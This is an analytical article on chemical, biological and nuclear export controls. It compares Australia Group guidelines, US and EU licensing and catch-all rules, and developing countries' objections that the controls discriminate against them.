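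Before approving a listed item, the exporting government should also satisfy itself that the buyer does not intend to re-export it, or that the recipient government would control any re-export under the same guidelines. Otherwise, it should obtain an assurance that nobody will transfer the item to a third country without its consent. Fellow members have already promised to apply the guidelines, so suppliers have a practical reason to treat them more leniently than other buyers.

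### Why treaty membership does not settle a licence

A nuclear supplier can check with the IAEA whether a country's safeguards are in force and whether inspectors have reported a breach. The BWC has no inspectorate, so a supplier of biological equipment has no equivalent body to ask. A working group of BWC parties has been discussing compliance and verification, and AG members encouraged progress on both in 2025. Until the parties agree on such measures, BWC membership shows that a state has promised not to make biological weapons but provides little evidence of whether it is keeping that promise.

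The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the CWC, but its routine inspections centre on chemicals in the treaty's three schedules, and the AG controls many precursors that are in none of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) added 24 of these unscheduled precursors to American controls. Those controls already covered others, including hydrogen fluoride and sodium cyanide, which both have large industrial markets. A country could therefore account for every scheduled chemical it holds while buying unscheduled ones for a weapons programme.

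States can also deceive the inspectors. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction. In 2025, after a change of government in Syria, AG members were still calling for the "complete and verified elimination" of its programme.

A finding of a violation is more informative than the absence of one, which leaves a supplier with the same questions about the recipient's capabilities and objectives. For example, three successive OPCW reports confirmed that riot control agents had been used as a method of warfare against Ukraine, and AG members deplored this use in 2025. A supplier can act on a finding like this.

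### The clause on favoured destinations

Examining every sale this closely would slow much harmless trade. The guidelines therefore let a government decide "whether and to what extent" to use expedited licensing for destinations it judges to have "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials.

The group keeps no common list of favoured destinations and has not defined "consistently excellent". A government does not have to explain its choices, and a country it leaves out cannot appeal to the group. Members can therefore favour different countries even though they share a control list that specifies details such as the volume of a tank.

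The clause does not define "expedited" either, which could mean a shorter form or a quicker decision. The United States and the European Union have gone further and allow many sales to favoured countries without an individual licence.

### The American country tables

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items. An exporter first finds the item's entry on the bureau's control list, which gives one or more reasons for control, such as "CB" for chemical and biological weapons. The exporter then looks up the recipient state in the Commerce Country Chart, published as the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*. A cross where the country's row meets the relevant column means the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies.

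The chart has three CB columns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, in the text current to 17 January 2026, explains what each of them covers:

- Column 1 covers two toxins, their genetic elements and the related technology. These need a licence for every destination, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.
- Column 2 covers chemical precursors, most listed pathogens and toxins, and the listed manufacturing equipment. These need a licence for every destination except AG members.
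- Column 3 covers certain medical products, which need a licence only for countries that the bureau lists as a chemical and biological concern.

Column 2 contains most of what the AG controls. For these items, the United States now checks whether a country belongs to the group instead of judging its credentials. This test is easy for exporters to apply, but a member whose conduct got worse would keep the exemption until Washington changed its rules, and a non-member with excellent controls does not get it.

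The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts states into Country Groups. Group A contains members of the supplier groups and some other partners, with AG members in A:3. Group D contains countries of concern, with separate columns for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. A fifth column, D:5, lists countries under a US arms embargo. Group E contains states that the United States considers supporters of terrorism or has placed under a unilateral embargo.

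Membership does not always bring favoured treatment. China, Russia and Belarus belong to the NSG, but the bureau leaves them out of A:4, its group for NSG members, so they do not get the nuclear exemption. The bureau has not faced a similar choice with A:3, its group for AG members, because none of the three belongs to the AG. The American exemption for AG members therefore depends partly on the AG having admitted only states that the United States is willing to trust.

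Group D includes some states that are not adversaries, such as Israel and Taiwan, which are also in Group A. Taiwan was in the chemical and biological column of Group D in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), and it is still marked in one column of the group. The United Arab Emirates was also in the chemical and biological column in 2011 but has since moved from Group D to Group A, although one of the licence exceptions is open only to approved entities there.

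Changes like these can follow general foreign policy as much as weapons concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026 after the White House decided to lift the arms embargo, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends the EAR to Remove Arms Embargo Designation on Cambodia* (2026). The bureau's *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* describes a review of all the groups to reflect national security and foreign policy, "including nonproliferation interests". American controls on AI chips also use these Country Groups.

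The rules can also favour a particular company in a country that is otherwise under suspicion. Hydrogen fluoride is an AG-listed precursor that chipmakers also use. In 2020 two semiconductor companies in China held "validated end-user" status for it, which let them receive it without a separate licence for each shipment.

### One fermenter, four destinations

The AG lists fermenters that hold at least 20 litres and can grow micro-organisms without releasing aerosols. The group lowered the threshold from 100 litres in 2002. The American entry, summarised in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Equipment Capable of Use in Handling Biological Materials*, also sets the threshold at 20 litres. The bureau controls these fermenters under CB Column 2 and, for a few countries, under separate anti-terrorism rules. An American company selling a 50-litre model would face the following requirements.

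| Recipient state | Status | Licence requirement | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | AG member | None under the CB rules | No application to review |
| Singapore | Non-member, party to the BWC and CWC | Licence needed | Case by case |
| China | Non-member, party to both treaties, in Group D | Licence needed | Case by case, and under the national-security policy for China |
| Russia | Non-member, party to both treaties, in Group D | Licence needed | Denial, with narrow exceptions |

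The sale to Germany does not need a CB licence unless the separate rules on weapons-related end uses apply. American law still applies to the fermenter after delivery, so the German buyer would generally need an American re-export licence to send it to Singapore.

For the sale to Singapore, officials would ask whether the fermenter would make a "material contribution" to the design, production, stockpiling or use of chemical or biological weapons. If so, they must refuse. The bureau's factors closely follow the AG's, including the importing country's non-proliferation credentials and the effectiveness of its export controls. The bureau adds one commercial factor, which is whether the parties already had a contract.

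Other government agencies take part in this review. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Processing for Biological Exports*, an agency that recommends denial must give a basis in the regulations, and an agency that does not reply within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go to a further stage before the government takes a final position. An ordinary pharmaceutical company in Singapore with a clear use for the tank should have a good chance of approval, though its supplier has to allow time for the review.

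Column 2 requires a licence to export the fermenter to any non-member, whether or not it is in Group D. China's place in Group D does matter for the medical products in Column 3. When officials review an application to export the fermenter, they assess the weapons risk for both China and Singapore, but apply an additional national-security policy to China.

The bureau applies a policy of denial to Russia, with exceptions for activities such as civil space cooperation. It uses nearly the same wording for nuclear dual-use items, and both provisions refer exporters to its wider sanctions on Russia and Belarus. A refusal may therefore reflect the sanctions more than any judgment by officials about how the buyer would use the fermenter. Iran and Cuba are under broader embargoes, for which exporters must consult a separate part of the regulations.

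The Australia Group secretariat stresses that a licence requirement is not a ban, and says members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion. The Russian case shows that a member's other policies can override this approach. The guidelines allow such restrictions for other reasons of public policy, if they are consistent with the member's treaty obligations.

### The EU's general authorisation

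The European Union favours a smaller number of destinations. Its dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, contains a general export authorisation called EU001, which lets exporters send most listed dual-use items to certain countries without applying for an individual licence. Exporters still have to meet reporting conditions, and the authorisation excludes the most sensitive items.

In the regulation as adopted in 2021, EU001 covers Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. It leaves out six AG members outside the EU: Argentina, India, Mexico, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. An EU company selling a listed item to one of these six needs another authorisation, even though an American competitor could ship a Column 2 item there without a CB licence.

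The difference may arise partly because EU001 covers goods from all the main supplier groups, so a destination has to be trusted with much more than chemical and biological equipment. This could explain why EU001 leaves out India, which is outside the NSG, but not why it leaves out Argentina and South Korea, which belong to the NSG, the AG and the main groups for missiles and conventional arms. The EU and the United States have chosen different destinations, as the AG's clause allows.

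Trade within the EU is freer still. EU members may apply the AG guidelines in light of their commitments to the Union, and most listed items can move between EU countries without an export licence.

### Joining the group and the benefits for a buyer

Membership benefits a recipient state, at least in trade with the United States, so the admission rules affect buyers as well as suppliers. A state that only imports listed items does not qualify. An applicant must meet the treaty and trade criteria, have national controls on every item in the AG's lists, and have a system for notifying other members of refusals while protecting commercial secrets.

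In the admission procedure Brockmann describes, a country first expresses interest, and the members decide whether to open proceedings. If none objects, the country submits a formal application detailing its laws and policies. The members examine it, may question the applicant, and then decide by consensus. The first stage spares a country from preparing a full application that members are not ready to consider, but it also lets any member stop the process early.

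The group grew from 15 countries at its founding in 1985 to 30 by 1996 and 40 by 2007, when Croatia joined. Since then it has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018. Brockmann finds this slow growth striking because many more states introduced export controls after Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004. Growth may have slowed partly because the group had run out of European candidates. Of the ten countries it admitted between 2000 and 2007, eight are now in the EU, and every EU state is already a member.

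Joining the AG can change whether exports to a country need a licence. As a member, India is in A:3, so an American company can send it the 50-litre fermenter without a CB licence. The company would need one for Singapore, although Brockmann counts Singapore among the states with advanced export control systems that have adopted the AG's lists. India is outside the NSG, however, so the American rules still require a licence to send it dual-use items on the NSG's list.

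Adherents get fewer benefits than members. The American exemption leaves out adherents such as Kazakhstan, which also appears in Group D. The AG invites adherents to meetings and offers them briefings and help with implementation. Brockmann suggests that some governments regard adherence as second-class membership, and he wants the group to spell out and expand the benefits of adhering. He also points to research suggesting that countries with comprehensive controls gain economically because suppliers trust them more. But under the American rule, a country could adopt every AG control and still need a licence for each Column 2 purchase until all existing members agreed to admit it.

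## How unlisted goods are caught and refusals are shared

The AG and NSG control lists are public, so buyers who want to evade them can read them. The AG lists fermenters of 20 litres or more, so a weapons programme could order several 15-litre fermenters instead, and the exporter would not normally need a licence. Catch-all controls are meant for orders like this, because they can require a licence for unlisted items.

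### Why lists are not enough

The AG could respond by lowering the threshold again, as it did in 2002. But each cut brings more ordinary laboratories into the licensing system, and a determined buyer can still order items below the new threshold.

Nilsson (2000), who worked on export policy at the US Commerce Department, recalled in *"Catch All" Controls* that, around the time of the Gulf War, American officials discovered Iraq had been using low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. He also reported that more than 95 per cent of American exports were not on any control list, which explains why governments can't solve the problem by listing everything.

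In a recent example, the United States restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China in October 2022, and the chip designer Nvidia went on selling Chinese customers slightly slower ones. American officials concluded that the slower chips were nearly as good for training AI models and extended the controls to them a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one type, the H800, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025).

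Suppliers can also avoid list-based controls. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send hydrogen fluoride and some related chemicals to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. The chemicals no longer crossed the Japanese border, so the requirement did not apply.

The AG's guidelines contain two partial remedies, both tied closely to the lists. The first is that the sale of an uncontrolled machine should still be controlled if a controlled component is its main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Officials weigh the component's quantity, value and technical know-how to decide. The second covers whole plants designed to produce a chemical or biological weapons agent or a listed precursor, whatever their size. Neither remedy covers the 15-litre tanks, which contain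 nothing on the list.

### From American rules to both groups

The United States adopted a catch-all for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended it to exports that might be related to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons. The initiative also put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals and set penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped spread chemical weapons or missile technology.

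The same announcement promised exporters faster decisions and a presumption of approval. As the Cold War ended, Washington removed many goods from its lists, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Nilsson described the catch-all as the tool for balancing this freer trade against the risk of weapons spreading. The government could license far fewer goods if exporters took more responsibility for knowing their customers.

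The AG added a catch-all for unlisted items to its guidelines in June 2002. It was the first export control group to do so publicly, according to the press release in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002). The NSG adopted a catch-all at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg to give members a basis in national law for controlling unlisted items that might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

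In 2002 the AG placed its catch-all among extra provisions that applied only to members. The current text, from 2015, includes it in the main guidelines, so a state that becomes an adherent promises both to control the listed items and to operate a catch-all. The rule on consulting about refusals still applies only to members.

### What the exporter must know

Suppose a company in an Australia Group country receives an order for 15-litre fermenters from an unfamiliar trading firm abroad. Under the group's guidelines, the company needs a licence if its government tells it that the fermenters "may be intended", wholly or partly, for chemical or biological weapons activities. The government does not have to prove what the buyer intends.

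The government may not know about the order, however. If the company is aware that the tanks are intended for weapons, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The guidelines do not require a company to report mere doubts.

The EU uses the same two tests. *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) required a licence once the authorities had informed the exporter that unlisted items "are or may be intended" for these weapons. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) replaced that law and keeps both the test and the duty to notify in Article 4. Article 4 also lets each member state require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use.

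Most member states have not taken up this option. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022), seven of the 27 reported doing so: Austria, Croatia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Belgium had done so in part, through Flanders and Wallonia. The other 19, including Germany, France and Italy, had not. A Dutch company with good reason to suspect the trading firm would therefore need a licence for the tanks, while a German company with the same suspicion would need one only if its government informed it of the risk or it became aware of the weapons use.

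American law has no separate test for suspicion, but it defines knowledge broadly. According to BIS (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance to industry, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer this awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A company that knows of a weapons use in this sense needs a licence straight away. It cannot meet this requirement by notifying the government and waiting for a decision.

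The bureau also publishes examples of "red flags", signs that a customer may not be what it claims. One is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the bureau's guidance effectively obliges exporters to look for such signs and resolve them before shipping.

| Situation | AG guidelines | EU Article 4 | US end-use rules |
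|---|---|---|---|
| The government informs the exporter | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The exporter is certain of a weapons use | Exporter notifies; authorities decide | Exporter notifies; authorities decide | Licence needed |
| The exporter only suspects a weapons use | No duty stated | Licence needed in some member states | Licence needed if the probability is high; otherwise the exporter must resolve red flags |
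| Exempt destinations | None named | None named for these weapons | None for chemical and biological weapons; a list of exempt countries for nuclear uses |

The American nuclear rule also covers more than the groups' catch-alls, which concern weapons. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), covers reprocessing, enrichment and heavy water plants even when they are under international safeguards. An American company would need a licence to send ordinary valves to an inspected enrichment plant, unless the plant was in an exempt country.

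### What Americans may support

A catch-all on goods does not cover help that involves no American goods, such as an American engineer repairing foreign equipment in a weapons laboratory abroad. The United States therefore also forbids "US persons" to "support" certain weapons work without a licence. US persons are its citizens and permanent residents, its companies and anyone on its territory. Support includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries, arranging such a shipment, and performing any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist the work.

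The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* draws the geographical limits differently for each kind of work:

- For chemical and biological weapons, the restriction applies everywhere in the world.
- For nuclear explosive devices, it applies everywhere except in a list of exempt countries.
- For missiles, it applies only to countries in two of the bureau's Country Groups.
- For whole plants that make chemical weapons precursors, it applies to every country outside the AG.
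- For military intelligence, it applies to named countries, including China and Russia, and to those in Country Group E.

The first two limits broadly match the treaties on these weapons. The limit on nuclear devices exempts some countries, but Energy and State Department rules still restrict what Americans can do there. The limit on precursor plants gives AG membership a further practical benefit. An American engineer can help build such a plant in a member country without this licence, but needs it for the same job in Singapore, which isn't a member.

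*Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, a 2021 BIS rule, made clear that these restrictions apply even when the goods involved fall outside American export rules. But CSET notes that American controls don't reach foreigners abroad who work with foreign-made items outside American jurisdiction, or activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreigners. They also miss people who neither know nor have been notified that their work could support a weapons programme.

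### "Is informed" letters

The knowledge test works badly when the government knows more than the exporter. Soon after the catch-all took effect, American companies complained that they could not tell which customers worried the government. Officials responded by setting up a process for informing them, and the notices are now called "is informed" letters.

In an "is informed" letter, the bureau tells one company or university that a particular transfer needs a licence, even though the item is not on any list. For nuclear uses, the bureau may send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a prohibited activity. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue or authorise the notice. That official may give notice orally but must send a signed letter within two working days. The letter states the items or activities it covers, how to apply for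 a licence and the policy the bureau will use to review the application.

Under BIS rules, the notice takes effect immediately, and an exporter may not proceed with a shipment already in transit when it arrives. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as one that breaches any other licence requirement. A company that knows of a weapons use needs a licence even if it has received no letter.

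A letter lets the government act on fresh intelligence without publishing it or waiting for the AG or the NSG to amend a list. But it binds only the exporter that receives it. A competitor that has not received one and does not know of the risk can lawfully sell the same item to the same buyer. The bureau can prevent this by writing to every likely supplier, but it may not know who they all are.

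It can also inform everyone at once by amending its regulations. The Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for some or all American goods, began partly as such a public notice. In an early-2000s edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* introduced the list with the words "Exporters are hereby informed". It made an exception for items that listed Indian and Pakistani entities needed for safe passenger flights.

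In October 2022 the bureau used its power to inform on a much larger scale. It told all US persons that they needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, saying that this work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston call this a novel judgment and report that the American allies they studied do not regard chip production as weapons work. Chip production is less closely linked to weapons than a fermenter is. Advanced chips can help a weapons designer run simulations, but most of a chip factory's output goes to other customers.

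### Denial notifications and the no-undercut rule

When one member refuses an export licence, the buyer can try to buy from a company in another member state. The second government may not know about the refusal, or may welcome the sale. If the sale goes ahead, the refusal has only briefly delayed the buyer, and the company that obeyed its government has lost an order to a foreign competitor. After a few such losses, companies would press their governments to approve more exports.

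Both groups try to prevent this by sharing refusals. The NSG set up its procedures for dual-use items in 1992. In the AG, a refusal works like this:

1. A member refuses to license the export of a listed item, such as a 50-litre fermenter, and sends the other members a confidential denial notification.
2. The buyer places an order with a company in another member state, which applies to its own government for a licence.
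3. Officials there check whether the new export is "essentially identical" to the refused one. For equipment, this means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same consignee (the party receiving the goods).
4. If it is, and the original refusal has not expired or been withdrawn, they must consult the member that refused.
5. After this consultation, they make their own decision.

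The no-undercut rule requires members to consult, but does not give the first member a veto. In practice, a refusal may have more influence than the rule gives it. The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, said that an NSG denial notification was intended to stop other members from approving similar transactions, and that members consulted when they disagreed with the original refusal. Consultation also lets the second government learn why the first was worried, which a short notification may not explain.

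If a weapons programme orders through a new front company, the consignee changes, so the order may fall outside the definition of "essentially identical" and not trigger the duty to consult. The second government can still refuse under the ordinary licensing factors, but only if it recognises who is behind the order.

### The gap for unlisted goods

The AG's rule has a larger gap because the guidelines exempt refusals "under national catch-all provisions" from the no-undercut policy. If the first member had refused the 15-litre fermenters instead of the 50-litre one, another member could approve the same sale to the same buyer without telling the first. Members are only encouraged to exchange information on such refusals. The exemption was in the 2002 guidelines and remained when the group revised them in 2015.

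The catch-all is meant for buyers who order just below the threshold, yet such a buyer can try one AG member after another more easily than a buyer of listed goods can. The first government to refuse may warn the others, and a friendly government would probably listen. But the group leaves this to goodwill, and a member with commercial reasons to sell has no duty to ask the others first.

Governments have sensible reasons to treat catch-all refusals differently. A catch-all refusal often rests on intelligence about one buyer, which a government may not want to share with more than forty others. National tests also differ, so a refusal based on suspicion in one country might have no legal basis in another. The hardest problem is that exporters need no licence for unlisted goods unless a catch-all applies, so a second government may never receive an application. A duty to consult before approving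 a sale would then have no effect unless that government first told its exporters that they needed a licence.

Some governments already share more than the AG requires. BXA reported its catch-all refusals to the NSG when the buyers were of nuclear concern. Under the EU's 2009 law, a member state that imposed a catch-all requirement had to inform the others where appropriate, and they had to give the information due consideration. Much of the law's procedure for refused licences also covered unlisted goods. The AG could adopt a similar arrangement without a treaty, though every member would have to agree.

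### How neutral the catch-all is

On paper, the catch-all depends on the use and the buyer, not the country. The American version for chemical and biological weapons, as it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* (2012), applies to weapons work "in or by any country or destination, worldwide", so a company shipping to Switzerland has the same duty as one shipping to Syria.

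The recipient state matters at several points. The American nuclear rule exempts some countries. Elsewhere, the government decides which countries to warn exporters about, and it will have more intelligence on those whose weapons ambitions already worry it. When an exporter applies for a licence under the nuclear rule, officials weigh much the same factors that the NSG lists for dual-use items. They also consider "intelligence data on the importing country's nuclear intentions and activities", according to the eCFR.

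Two universities could therefore order the same unlisted vacuum pump and receive different answers because they are in different countries. This may be fair, since a pump bound for a country with a secret enrichment programme carries a greater risk than one bound for a country without nuclear ambitions, and officials should take that into account. But the refused university can't see or contest the evidence, and neither can a buyer refused under the NSG's Non-Proliferation Principle.

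The catch-all can also be fairer to individual buyers than a list of countries. It lets an American supplier ship unlisted goods to a dairy in a distrusted country without a licence, if no other control applies and nothing suggests a weapons use. It can also catch a front company in a trusted country, which a rule based only on destination would miss. How much buyers gain depends on whether exporters judge each one individually.

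Exporters have an incentive to refuse doubtful orders, because refusing loses them one sale, whereas shipping may lead to a prosecution. A small firm without the staff to investigate a buyer in an unfamiliar country may find it easiest to refuse every order from there. Lawyers call this over-compliance, because the company gives up trade that the law allows.

The bureau's less formal warnings add to the pressure. It sends "red flag" letters about customers that may have passed on earlier purchases illegally, and "supplier list" letters that name foreign companies it suspects of diverting goods. Unlike "is informed" letters, these don't impose a licence requirement. But a company that can't resolve a red flag should drop the sale or apply for a licence, and if it ships anyway, BIS will treat this as an aggravating factor in any penalty. Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export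 Diversion Risks* (2024) summarises the warnings as telling companies to voluntarily stop doing business with certain customers or check them further; stopping is less work for a busy company.

A foreign company may not know that it is under suspicion. In 2024 the bureau sent exporters a list of nearly 700 foreign suppliers but did not publish it, and a spokesperson declined to comment on why, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). Many of the names also appeared in a public database run by a British non-governmental project, so some companies could have found out that way. The campaign concerned goods reaching Russia through third countries, not secret nuclear or biological programmes, but exporters of laboratory equipment face similar incentives.

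There is little evidence on over-compliance. The bureau's guidance and the law firm's advice explain why a company might refuse a whole country, but neither measures how often companies do so. Licensing statistics don't measure it either, because an exporter that turns down an order without applying for a licence leaves no official record. A credible estimate would need something like a survey of exporters, or of buyers in several countries who had tried to order the same unlisted goods.

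Evidence on how evenly governments use the catch-all is limited. The EU figures show clear differences in national law, but they don't show how many exports each government stopped or where the goods were going. Supplier states also disagree about what a catch-all is for. Allen and Goldston found that American allies mostly confine theirs to weapons of mass destruction and military uses, whereas China's 2020 export control law covers any use likely to endanger its "national security or national interests" and leaves these terms largely undefined. Denial notifications could show whether refusals fall mainly on a few recipient states, but the groups keep them confidential.

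## The charge that the controls discriminate against developing countries

Governments whose buyers face these licences and refusals have objected to them for decades, mostly through the Non-Aligned Movement. The Movement has about 120 member states, nearly all developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. States that wanted to stay out of both Cold War blocs founded it in Belgrade in 1961. It acts as a caucus at the United Nations and treaty conferences, where its chair, currently Uganda, speaks for the members.

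At its 2006 summit in Havana, the Movement complained of "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" and called for control arrangements open to all states. Complaints like this usually combine four claims:

- The controls breach the peaceful-uses clauses of the treaties.
- A minority of states writes the rules, without the states that have to live with them.
- The controls block or delay legitimate trade.
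- Favoured states escape the standard that applies to everyone else.

These claims need separate answers. A lawful rule can still be unfair, and an unfair one may do little damage to trade.

### What the peaceful-uses clauses promise

Article IV of the NPT protects the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II", the articles that ban the spread of nuclear weapons. A second paragraph commits parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Critics of the controls read the two paragraphs together and conclude that a supplier discriminates if it sells reactor parts to one party but not to another. But the words "without discrimination" appear only in the first paragraph, which concerns what a country may do itself. The second paragraph covers only the exchange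 that is "possible" and does not specify who decides what is possible. The critics' best reply is that, in practice, a right to build reactors is of little use to a country that cannot buy the parts.

The BWC's drafters borrowed this wording. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on the convention's cooperation clause, traces it to a draft that Soviet-bloc governments submitted in 1971. Non-aligned states proposed amendments, including a duty to cooperate on the "development and application" of advances in biology, and these met little opposition. Most governments were then more concerned with disarmament. The clause also gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join.

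A government licensing a fermenter export must also respect Article III, the convention's ban on helping anyone acquire biological weapons. The convention does not rank Article III against Article X or define how much cooperation Article X requires. According to the preprint, each party interprets Article X for itself and judges its own compliance by that interpretation.

The critics' strongest text is Article XI of the CWC. It bars parties from maintaining among themselves "any restrictions, including those in any international agreements" that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the convention. The critics argue that the convention already lists dangerous chemicals, restricts their transfer and provides for inspections, so a party in good standing should not face a second layer of controls drawn up elsewhere. Suppliers rely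 on the word "incompatible". The convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, whatever the chemical, so they argue that a licence check that serves this duty is compatible by definition.

The suppliers have the stronger argument about controls in general. None of the three clauses gives a buyer a right to a particular item from a particular seller, and all three treaties forbid help with weapons. But an individual refusal could still breach one of the clauses. If a member withheld a fermenter from a compliant state to protect its own manufacturers, or because of an unrelated dispute with that state's government, it would struggle to reconcile the refusal with Article X.

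The Australia Group's guidelines do little to rule this out. As Brockmann notes, governments that adopt them promise, in line with Articles X and XI, not to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute to CBW activities or terrorism". Almost everything on the group's lists could contribute to a chemical or biological weapon, which is why the group listed it. Taken literally, the promise protects only trade that the members had no reason to control. The secretariat says that in practice members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion, which is more generous than the guidelines require.

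### The chemical weapons negotiations

Critics base their grievance over the CWC on a statement made during its negotiation as well as on its wording. As the negotiations neared their end in 1992, developing countries asked why they should open their chemical industries to inspection if the Australia Group would go on restricting sales to them afterwards. On 6 August 1992, the Australian ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, answered for the group at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said the group's members would review their export measures as the convention came into operation, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties that fully complied with it.

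The group kept its controls after the convention took effect in 1997. Its members maintained that the controls were consistent with the convention and helped them carry it out. They could also point out that O'Sullivan had promised relief only to parties in full compliance and had not said who would judge compliance.

Still, governments that had accepted inspections partly because of this statement had reason to feel misled. The group has since expanded its lists, and it still has no procedure for a party with a clean inspection record to ask members to lift their controls. The later discovery that Syria had kept part of its chemical programme after joining the convention supports the suppliers' caution, but they had decided to keep their controls long before then.

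### The failed biological weapons protocol

The same dispute returned in the talks on a protocol meant to add inspections to the BWC. In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate it and made cooperation under Article X one of the group's four topics. The preprint on Article X describes cooperation and export controls as among the most fiercely contested issues in the talks.

Most delegations agreed that export controls had some value in keeping biological weapons from spreading, but they disagreed about who should run them. In 1994 China and several other states called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. Others wanted to bring export controls under the convention itself, or to create a body that would rule on refused transfers. The Movement also sought a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review how parties carried out Article X.

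A body ruling on refusals would have changed the position of buyers more than any other proposal. If an exporter's government had blocked the sale of a fermenter to a vaccine maker in a developing country, the buyer's government could have asked the body to examine the refusal, and the exporter's government would have had to justify it. Supplier governments held that preventing dangerous transfers under Article III was a national responsibility. They also had a practical objection, because refusals often rest on secret intelligence. But if a government never has to show its evidence to outsiders, they cannot tell whether it refused a sale because of a weapons risk or for commercial or political reasons.

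The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and the talks collapsed. According to the preprint, export controls may have slowed the talks but were not the main cause of the collapse. In *BWC at 50*, an article on Global South views of the convention, Sharma (2025) attributes the long-standing western resistance to concerns about on-site inspections and national sovereignty. She argues that parties cannot put Article X into practice without legally binding compliance measures, since dual-use technology is hard to oversee once it has been transferred.

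One of the main defences Australia Group members offer is that they must judge buyers of biological goods for themselves because no inspectorate does it for them. This defence is weakened by the fact that the United States, one of the group's most important members, did more than any other state to prevent the creation of such an inspectorate. Inspections would have given a compliant country some way to show its compliance, although suppliers would still have needed to use judgement, as Syria's case shows for chemicals.

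### Quieter years after Resolution 1540

The argument became less heated after the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. The vote was unanimous, with Algeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, voting in favour. Some developing countries disliked the Council making law for every state, but the resolution required each of them to run its own export controls. Several set up licensing systems with help from American and EU programmes, and some adopted the Australia Group's lists in the process. A government that licenses exports itself can hardly object to export controls in principle, so the question of who writes the lists became more important.

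The 2010 NPT review conference left that question unresolved. It encouraged parties to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when they drew up national controls. The NSG cites this in its history, published by the IAEA, as an example of support for its work. A non-member could reply that 48 governments negotiated the NSG's guidelines and the other 140 or so had no part in them. Both sides could accept the phrase because it did not name any guidelines.

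### China's resolutions at the United Nations

China reopened the dispute in 2021 with a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021).

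The resolution urged states to take concrete measures to promote cooperation on peaceful uses, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". It is not binding, and that clause lets a supplier argue that its existing controls already comply. China's foreign ministry set out a wider purpose in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), which was to strengthen the role of the United Nations and protect every member's right to use science and technology peacefully. A stronger UN role would move the discussion from groups in which suppliers set the rules to a body where developing countries have most of the votes.

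In 2022 the United Nations published a report of governments' views on the subject, including submissions from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Venezuela. The General Assembly adopted a second resolution with the same title on 7 December 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024.

Developing countries did not all side with China in the 2021 vote. Even if every vote in favour had come from the Movement, about forty of its members would still have abstained, voted against or stayed away. The actual number was higher, because some votes in favour, including China's own, came from outside the Movement. The opposition also extended beyond the Australia Group, which has 42 member countries, so at least 11 of the 53 votes against came from elsewhere.

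India abstained on all three resolutions. It had reasons to vote in favour, having helped to found the Movement and spent decades under nuclear export restrictions. But by 2021 it belonged to the Australia Group and wanted to join the NSG, and it had little wish to help a Chinese initiative while China was blocking its NSG application. Abstaining let India avoid voting against either the Movement's traditional position or a group it had joined.

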